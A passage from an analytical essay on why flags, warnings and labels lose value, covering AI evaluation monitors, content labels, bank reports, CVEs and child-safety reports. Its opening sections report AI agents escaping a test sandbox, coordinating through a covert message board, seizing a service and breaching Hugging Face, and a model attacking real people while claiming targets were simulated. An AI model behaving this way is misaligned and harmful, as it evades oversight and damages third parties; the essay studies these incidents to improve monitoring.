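Williams and colleagues also made the flag rare again by giving the new model the openings of real conversations with an earlier model and having it write the next reply. All three rates in the table then came within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so a remark about tests would again stand out. But ordinary conversations seldom contain the situations that evaluators worry about most. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

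It would be a mistake for evaluators to use the flag to excuse bad behaviour. If they discarded every run in which Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test, they would lose 96% of their evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in such a run is weaker evidence, because the model may have been behaving well for the test.

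### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

A monitor for hacking has a similar problem in a test of hacking ability, because the task itself involves hacking. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several warnings in the weeks before it.

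Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents in separate runs were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

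On 5 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert after heavy activity by the agents had made an internal software service unavailable. This time the responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

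Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the internal service. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and stopped the active tests. On 20 July they found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the breach. The 19 July alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the breach had ended.

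Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Did responders discount the warnings?

One possible explanation is that the responders discounted suspicious activity because cybersecurity tests produce it all the time. Suppose that 90% of agents breaking out of their environment perform a port sweep. If only 0.1% of ordinary coding runs do so, a port sweep in a coding run has a likelihood ratio of 900. If 60% of ordinary hacking tests do so, a port sweep in a hacking test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. These numbers are invented, but with a difference like this, it could be reasonable to worry less about the alert on 27 June after tracing it to ExploitGym. Security analysts would call such an alert a benign trigger.

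This explains the response to the port sweep better than the response to the investigation's findings. Nobody had designed ExploitGym to include a message board shared between separate runs, so the board was strong evidence that something had gone wrong, even in a hacking test. If the on-call staff discounted the board too, they may have been judging everything from the test by what they expected of it. They may also have thought the behaviour familiar, because OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool and models often look for ways to cheat in tests. OpenAI's report doesn't give the staff's reasons, so this is conjecture.

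The report supports another explanation more directly. It states that in early July the message board's existence and the significance of the communication between agents were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had found the message board on 27 June, and an internal team had seen it a month before that. The flags had by then prompted investigations, but what the investigators learned did not reach the people who could have connected one warning with the next.

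The response on 5 July also fits this explanation better. Responders who had stopped taking alerts from cybersecurity tests seriously would hardly have taken a service offline and rebuilt it. They seem to have treated the problem as a software fault, which they repaired. The tests resumed two days after the alert, with agents that were still inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI observes that such agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and several of its remedies concern who must hear about an incident and who can stop a test.

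OpenAI's report does not name alert fatigue as a cause. The closest it comes is a remark that the incident reinforced the need for "higher-fidelity signals", which could mean that existing alerts were too often false. Discounting of alerts and poor communication could both have contributed, since staff who consider an alert routine have little reason to tell their managers about it. Judging how much discounting mattered would require knowing how many port-sweep alerts cybersecurity tests had set off before 27 June, and how often anyone had stopped a test because of one.

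The chain-of-thought monitoring described earlier was unlikely to help because OpenAI had focused it on internal coding agents, and ExploitGym was a research workload. In March, the company had said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that figure referred to internal coding agents, not tests like this one. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. Having studied what the agents did, it believes the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

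An extra day's notice would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and people at OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has therefore also changed its response to severe alerts, and now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Tracing the port sweep to ExploitGym would not have met that standard, because it showed where the activity came from but not that it was harmless. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, though, and the port sweep on 27 June might not have counted as one. It also means that each false alert staff can't quickly dismiss now interrupts research.

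## Do content labels lose value when they appear everywhere?

Content labels are flags for the public, who have no duty to check anything. People typically spend only a few seconds on a social media post, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, so a label has to be useful almost at a glance.

Researchers distinguish process labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how an item was made, from harm labels, such as "Misleading", which warn that it may deceive. An AI picture beside an accurate news story merits only a process label, while an old photograph passed off as today's news merits only a harm label.

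*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which plain AI labels and labels that warned of harm both reduced belief in misleading posts. The AI labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts, and the harm warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. But AI labels take much less work to apply, because software can often tell from a file that AI helped to make it, whereas somebody has to investigate whether a claim is false.

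### When most work involves some AI

Suppose a feed contains 200 AI-generated images and 800 photographs, and that 20% of the generated images and 2% of the photographs are misleading, for a total of 56 misleading images. The platform labels every image in which AI played any part. The table shows what happens to the label as more photographers use AI to retouch their pictures, assuming that retouching doesn't make a photograph more likely to mislead.

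| Photographs retouched with AI | Images with the label | Misleading share of labelled images | Likelihood ratio for "misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 600 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 1 |

The label is accurate in every row, but in the last row it no longer helps anyone find misleading images, because it covers both retouching and full generation. A separate label for fully generated images would keep its likelihood ratio of 4.2 in every row.

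Meta had this problem in 2024. In May it began labeling posts on its platforms "Made with AI", relying partly on signals that other companies' tools write into files. It then found that the label also appeared on photographs with minor AI edits, which surprised many of their creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. By July Meta had changed the wording to "AI info", which people can click for details. Meta concedes in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) that the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations".

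The "AI info" label applies to both retouched photographs and wholly invented ones. The change made the label more accurate by making it vaguer, and readers who don't click on it still can't tell the two apart. Readers may assume that a labeled image is wholly invented. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI labels reduced trust in news headlines because participants thought AI had written the whole text.

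Mathematics may be approaching the same point. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). If these disclosures are complete and truthful, they are as informative about AI use as a yes-or-no label can be, because such a label is most informative when both answers are equally common. But an editor may instead want to find proofs that no human has followed step by step. When half of all papers carry a disclosure, choosing from those papers can at most double the chance of finding such a proof compared with choosing at random. If 90% carried one, the chance could rise by at most 11%. A note on which steps AI supplied could be useful even if every paper had one.

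Researchers who study other kinds of content also recommend more detailed labels. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), which is about news, argues that a disclosure should specify how, when and where in the process someone used AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines how people recognise "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content, and concludes that yes-or-no labels lack the information people use to judge what they see. However, more detailed labels take longer to read, which is a drawback when people look at a post for only a few seconds.

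### What a missing label comes to mean

Once some items are labelled, readers may also draw conclusions about the unlabelled ones. How far they should do so depends on how many items that should have labels lack them. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand. They looked for deepfakes, which are realistic generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass as authentic. In contexts such as elections and public security, platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified.

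If 10% of posts were deepfakes and platforms labelled a third of them and no authentic posts, 6.9% of unlabelled posts would be deepfakes. If half of all posts were deepfakes and platforms still labelled a third of them, that share would be 40%. In either case, the absence of a label is only weak evidence that a post is authentic.

The "implied truth effect" occurs when people treat a missing warning as a sign of truth. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that a perfectly rational reader could do this. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has probability p of being true, and fact-checkers put a warning on a share s of false headlines but never on a true one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a headline without a warning is true is

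P(true | no warning) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If half of all headlines are true and half of the false ones have warnings, 67% of the headlines without warnings are true. Readers are right to trust headlines without warnings more than before, but they will also trust the false ones among them more.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines had the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These changes are small, possibly because many participants didn't notice or understand the warning. When the researchers asked some participants about headlines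 without warnings, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

In the second experiment, 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline. The warning, the word "FALSE" stamped across the headline in red, was more conspicuous than in the first experiment. When no headlines had warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines had warnings, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. The average for all false headlines was therefore about 21%, so the warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall.

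If the two effects stayed the same size, warnings would have to cover more than about 32% of false headlines to reduce their sharing. That is close to the 33% coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes, but the comparison is loose because AI labels differ from fact-checks, and a rational reader would infer less from a missing warning if warnings were rarer.

In a third condition, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, so participants could tell that unstamped headlines had not been checked. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Providing both stamps would be much more work for fact-checkers, since most headlines are true and each would need checking.

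### How AI labels affect belief and sharing

An AI label is a weaker warning than "FALSE", but people may still take it as a sign that a post is false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, split equally among the four combinations of true or false claims and AI-generated or human-made images. In one group, every AI image had a label. Half of the labelled posts were true and half were false, so the label gave no information about whether a claim was false (a likelihood ratio of 1).

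Participants used the labels to judge whether claims were true. Those who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than participants who saw no labels. The effects were small. For false claims with AI images, participants were right 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

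The researchers chose the equal split, and an AI label might be a better guide to falsehood in a real feed. They couldn't find enough true posts with realistic AI images on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. But fact-checking sites mostly collect doubtful claims, and true posts with AI images will probably become more common.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan asked 877 German Instagram users whether the events in 12 posts had really happened. Six posts showed real photographs and six showed images generated or altered with AI. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images, chosen at random, had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.02. The increase was statistically clear only for the real photographs.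 An increase limited to real photographs would be a benefit, but the sample was too small to show whether unlabelled AI images gained less. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had almost identical effects, which suggests that participants treated both as a general reason for caution.

In two much larger experiments with 11,044 participants in total, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels reduced people's belief in posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled images, apparently because labels made other images seem more authentic by comparison but also made people more sceptical of images in general, and these effects cancelled out. The labels also did not change whether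 people thought the political images were truthful, or whether people intended to engage with them.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions asked, since a person can accept that AI made an image and still believe the event happened. Persuasion is a separate question. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. Most believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how much the message changed their views.

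An image's source can still affect trust. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought even the real photograph was AI-made. Readers who believed an image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even if the image was real, and labels did little to correct these mistakes. Publishers therefore have a reason to avoid AI images, and those who use them have a reason not to label them.

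### When every item has a label

Most of these experiments compared some labels with none, so they don't show what happens when labels become universal. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes the closest test, a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles. When every profile had an AI label, people trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile had a human label. When the profiles were mixed, people trusted those with an AI label significantly less.

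People in that experiment seem to have used the label to compare profiles, which they couldn't do when all the labels were the same. The result may not carry over to news or to a feed that people see every day. But it suggests that as AI labels spread, the distrust they cause could fade, along with any protection they offer. Habituation could weaken the labels further.

California's chemical warnings are a much older case. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. A business doesn't have to give a warning if the exposure is low enough, which for a carcinogen means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. But if someone sues, the business has to prove that the exposure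 is that low, while a sign costs very little.

Warnings now appear in car parks, hotels, restaurants and shops, and on products from furniture to food supplements. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. The state exempted coffee the following year after concluding that drinking it posed no significant cancer risk.

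A Proposition 65 warning has both faults of a broad AI label. It appears in very many places, and it doesn't distinguish a trace of a chemical from a dangerous dose. Since 2018, California has required standard full-length warnings to name at least one chemical, but a name without a dose helps only readers who already know the chemical.

Health warnings on social media have had similar problems. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of TikTok's COVID-19 labels. Of the videos examined, 37.3% were harmless but had a warning, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none.

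*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues against disclosure rules in general. It claims that people seldom read the information that laws require others to give them, and often can't use it when they do. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb. Even short ones compete for attention, so each new rule makes the existing ones less effective. Lawmakers keep adding rules because they are easy to pass and hard to oppose.

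Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, replied that a disclosure can succeed even if few customers understand it, because it may change what sellers do. Under Proposition 65, for example, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had the caramel colouring in their colas changed in 2012 so that the drinks would not need a cancer warning. *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) similarly found that disclosure often affects the people who provide information more than those who receive it, for better or worse. It also argued that simple, standardised and vivid disclosures work better.

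These replies are strongest when sellers can avoid the label by removing a hazard. A drinks company that changes its recipe has made its product safer by the law's own standard, but an illustrator who gives up an AI retouching tool to avoid a label hasn't made the picture more truthful. A warning also puts less pressure on a company when all its competitors have the same one.

### Labelling rules in the EU and China

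Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for marks that software reads and labels that people see. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks in the systems' outputs. Those who use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and a four-month grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

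The EU's rules limit the number of visible labels in several ways. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 exclude standard edits such as cropping and colour adjustment, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duty to disclose it. AI text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Content also counts as a deepfake only if it could falsely appear authentic, so the visible label partly warns of harm and should be more informative than a label on everything made or edited with AI.

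A draft code of practice from March 2026 also proposed more detail. According to Sekwenz, it had one icon for fully AI-generated content and another for human work that AI had partly modified, with room for a further layer of explanation. The Commission published the final code in June. It is voluntary, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), so companies can choose other ways to comply.

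The exemptions make a missing label harder to interpret. An unlabelled news article in the EU may have been written by a journalist, or by an AI and then approved by an editor. An unlabelled video may be a real recording, a private person's deepfake, or a deepfake that a professional illegally failed to label. Companies unsure whether an exemption applies may also add labels to protect themselves, which would bring back some of the labels the exemptions were meant to prevent.

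China's rules are broader. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. The number of visible labels should therefore grow with the use of AI. If 80% of new images had a visible label, a labeled image could be at most 1.25 times as likely to be misleading as the average new image.

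The Chinese rules also penalise anyone who labels human-made content as AI-generated, which gives companies a reason not to label everything as a precaution. Platforms must distinguish between content that is AI-generated, content that may be, and content that they suspect is. These grades describe the strength of the evidence, not how much of the work AI did.

### Marks for software

The best argument for marking every item is that software can check every mark without getting tired. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 images a day, each with a machine-readable mark that describes what AI did to it. AI adjusted the colours or removed noise in 9,000 of them and generated the other 1,000, 20 of which were submitted as eyewitness photographs. The newspaper's software could read all the marks and flag only those 20 images, or 0.2% of the total, for its editors.

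This works because the marks differ. If all 10,000 recorded only that someone had used AI, they would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for software as well as for a person. Sekwenz reports that the March draft of the EU code encouraged more detailed marks that identify the AI system, its provider, the time and the kind of change. A visible label with all this information would be unreadable in a feed, but software could store it until someone needed it.

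The marks also have to remain in the file after it is uploaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them wherever the platforms allowed, for a total of 59 uploads. Fifteen of the 17 files contained detectable marks, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads, ranging from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could detect. Anyone who saved such a file and reposted it elsewhere would probably do so without most of its marks.

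A mark can therefore be strong evidence of AI use even though a missing mark means little. For the same reason, marking human-made work may become more useful than marking AI work. Suppose 90 of every 100 images are made by AI, the other 10 are photographs, and 60% of marks survive. If the AI images are marked, 54 still have a mark, and only 22% of the 46 unmarked images are photographs. If cameras mark the photographs instead, only six images still have a mark, but a viewer can be confident that all six are photographs.

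YouTube already does something like this. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, it displays the notice "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when signed metadata in the file confirms it. The notice works like Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamp, but it verifies a recording's origin, not the claim someone makes with it. An old video of a real flood would qualify even if its caption gave the wrong year and country.

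## Why do organisations raise more flags than anyone can use?

A publisher who doesn't know whether a picture legally needs an AI label can add one in seconds, while leaving it off might lead to a fine. People have similar reasons to raise many other kinds of flags. Someone who fails to flag a real case may be blamed for it, but if they raise a needless flag, someone else has to spend time reading it.

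Suppose a flag takes $5 of the sender's time and $50 of the reader's, and an unflagged real case causes $1 million of harm, which the sender has to pay for. The sender does best to flag every case with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being real, since $5 is 1/200,000 of $1 million. If the sender also had to pay for the reader's time, flagging would be worthwhile only when that chance was above about 1 in 18,000. The sender therefore raises too many flags even though the penalty exactly matches the harm. A larger penalty, or a flag that took less of the sender's time, would increase the excess.

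### How fines can make bank reports useless

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyses this problem in the reports that American banks file on possible money laundering. Since 1996 banks have had to report any activity they consider suspicious, a term the rules leave vague so criminals can't plan around it. Banks that failed to report have paid heavy fines, including $50 million by AmSouth Bank. But banks pay nothing for reporting an innocent customer, and one such report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

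The model has a bank, an authority and a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank first pays to examine the transfer, which then looks either suspicious or innocent. In an invented example, 1% of transfers are laundering and the examination is right 90% of the time. About 10.8% of transfers then look suspicious, and 8.3% of those are laundering, compared with 0.112% of those that look innocent.

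Next, the bank decides whether to file a report. A short form can't convey everything the bank knows, so the authority sees only whether a report exists. It investigates harder when laundering is more likely. Suppose that, if the bank reports only suspicious transfers, the authority has a 50% chance of discovering laundering in a reported transfer and a 0.673% chance in an unreported one.

The authority fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report. For a transfer that looks innocent, the chance of this is 0.112% times 0.673%, or about 1 in 133,000. If a report costs $100 to file, a fine above about $13.3 million makes it cheaper for the bank to report every transfer than to leave the innocent-looking ones unreported.

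Once every transfer has a report, the reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, like Monitor C's flags. The authority can do no better than investigate all transfers equally, with a 6% chance of finding laundering in each. The table assumes that examining a transfer costs the bank $20.

| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank reports | Laundering among reported transfers | Share of laundering discovered |
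|---|---|---|---|
| Too low to make examination worthwhile | Nothing | None reported | 6% |
| $0.5 million to $13.3 million | The 10.8% that look suspicious | 8.3% | 45% |
| Above $13.3 million | Everything | 1% | 6% |

The highest fines give a worse result than the lowest, because the bank pays for examinations and reports that achieve nothing. The authority is right to give these reports no weight, so alert fatigue does not contribute to the result.

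The collapse is sudden because the model allows only two levels of suspicion. Real banks see many levels, so larger fines would presumably make their reports gradually less informative. The result also depends on all reports being alike. A bank that reported everything could still help the authority by grading each report, unless it feared blame for grading a real case too low.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

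Takáts's first remedy is to lower fines to the middle range. The right fine is smaller when laundering is more harmful, because the authority then investigates more and is more likely to find unreported cases. In the example, a 50% increase in harm would lower both limits of the range by a third. Takáts suggests that raising fines under the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001 may therefore have been a mistake. Authorities could also promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines.

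Lower fines may not be enough if reports are cheap to file. Suppose software reduces the cost of filing from $100 to $1. Any fine above about $133,000 now makes the bank report everything, but a fine below about $332,000 is too small to make examining transfers worthwhile, so no fine will make the bank examine transfers instead of reporting them all.

Takáts's second remedy, a fee for each report, solves this. With a fee of $2, fines between about $336,000 and $398,000 would make the bank examine transfers and report only the suspicious ones. The authority could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee only has to make each additional report costly. But banks would also pay the fee on good reports, and regulators may find it awkward to charge banks for helping them.

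### Do banks really cry wolf?

The evidence in Takáts's 2006 draft fits the model but is limited. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, worried that banks thought the way to avoid scrutiny was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

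These are national totals over a few years in which much else changed. For example, prosecutors may have shifted their attention to terrorism after 2001. The figures also include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out reports that helped convict someone of a more serious crime.

Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened in some way, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

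The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. It shows that pressure and the number of reports can both rise without making the reports worse. But because the model allows for both better and worse reporting under pressure, a regulator can't use it to set a fine without knowing where the turning point lies, and neither study locates it.

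### More than 100,000 software flaws

Software security also produces a very large number of flags, and fear of fines has little to do with it. Most publicly disclosed software flaws receive an identifier called a CVE, and each new CVE warns users that they may need to install a fix. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

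Attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year. The share was 1.9% a year earlier. Assuming half of 2025's CVEs had appeared by the end of June, newly exploited flaws rose only from about 460 to 495, while CVEs rose by almost half.

The 1.4% only approximates the precision of a CVE. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by CVEs, partly because the number of CVEs has grown as more organisations gained the right to issue them. A flaw that nobody has exploited may also have been worth fixing, since the fix may have prevented an attack.

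Some CVEs do result from caution. The developers of the Linux operating system began issuing their own in February 2024 and have since assigned them to thousands of bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026). According to the Linux kernel documentation, almost any bug in the kernel, the system's core, might be exploitable, and the team that assigns the numbers is "overly cautious". Assigning an extra number takes the team little effort, but users then have to work out whether it matters to them.

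Easier detection better explains the surge in 2026. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs and the amount of software continuing to grow.

Organisations that raise more flags because they fear blame lower their standards, so their additional flags should be weaker than their earlier ones. Easier detection can produce more flags of the same quality. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. This favours easier detection as the explanation, although with only 14 cases the true share could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

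### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the often overstretched people who look after each project. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gave these totals on 2 November:

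| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 13% of the 37,966 findings, because it relies on people to check them and calls their work "the rate limiting step". A bank that over-reports would have reported them all. AI made flaws much easier to find without making them correspondingly easier to confirm and repair.

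Press coverage gave a lower number of fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of 217 findings marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. Even the higher count is only 12% of the reported flaws, though the share should rise as maintainers work through them.

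The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But they counted duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as real. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check, some at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since 26 October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be made publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

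Grading findings by severity has not solved the problem either. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the grades that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% critical or high, so the maintainers could have agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high grades. When nearly every finding gets a high grade, the grade does little to help a maintainer choose what to read first.

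Takáts's explanation doesn't fit Anthropic, which pays no fine for a flaw it doesn't report. VulnCheck has wondered whether the project is mainly marketing, but VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and, as Cornelißen points out, has its own commercial interest. Whatever Anthropic's motive, maintainers bear much of the burden of its reports, so the argument for charging the sender still applies.

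Maintainers could require a working demonstration of each flaw. This would be better than a flat fee because a demonstration is much easier to produce for a real flaw than for a false one. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted search checks every finding and includes a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the findings. But 120 reports are far easier to deal with than 5,000, so the demonstrations may be only part of the reason so many were fixed.

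### Child-safety reports that investigators could not use

Fear of missing a case is a more plausible explanation for the surge in reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports of child sexual abuse material to law enforcement. US law requires online companies to report such material when they know of it, and companies that knowingly fail to do so face fines. The centre received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* puts the total for 2025 at more than a million, the "vast majority" from Amazon.

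Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon had found the material in data it collected to train AI models, and removed it before training. Amazon did not tell the centre where the material came from, so investigators could not trace the people responsible or their victims. According to Engadget, the centre called Amazon's reports "inactionable", while other companies' AI-related reports included information police could use. Amazon replied that it had warned the centre of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

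Even if every report correctly identified abuse material, the reports could still have been useless as leads. Amazon sent about 380,000 of them in the first half of 2025, or 78%, so at most 22% could have been usable. Investigators could at least set Amazon's reports aside by sender name, but the authorities in Takáts's model deal with only one bank, so they can't filter reports this way.

The flood of reports did more damage to public statistics. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material, as Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out. Amazon had matched its training data against a database of known images of real victims. But the reports had a "Generative AI" box ticked, which many people took to mean that AI had made the images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how the press misread the numbers,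 and MediaPost made the same mistake.

Amazon said it aimed to over-report so as not to miss any cases, which is the behaviour Takáts describes. But caution alone can't explain the volume. Amazon used an automatic scan, according to NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material*, so each additional report probably cost it almost nothing. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that fears even a small penalty will report very weak cases if reporting is nearly free.

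Takáts's remedies would not help much here. A lower fine or a fee per report might reduce the number of reports, but investigators still wouldn't know where an image came from. A fee might even discourage companies from scanning their training data, which is worth doing for its own sake. Requiring companies to record the source of each file when they collect it would address the problem directly.

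### The Supreme Court's materiality standard

American securities law faced a similar problem over what companies must tell their shareholders. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a shareholder complained that a request for shareholders' votes on a deal between two companies had left out important facts. The rules prohibit leaving out a "material" fact if this makes the request misleading, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "material" means.

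A lower court had treated any fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this test because almost any fact might be important to somebody. Bracewell's *Materiality in Review* (2024) quotes the Court's fear that managers worried about liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's stricter test, a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would find it important.

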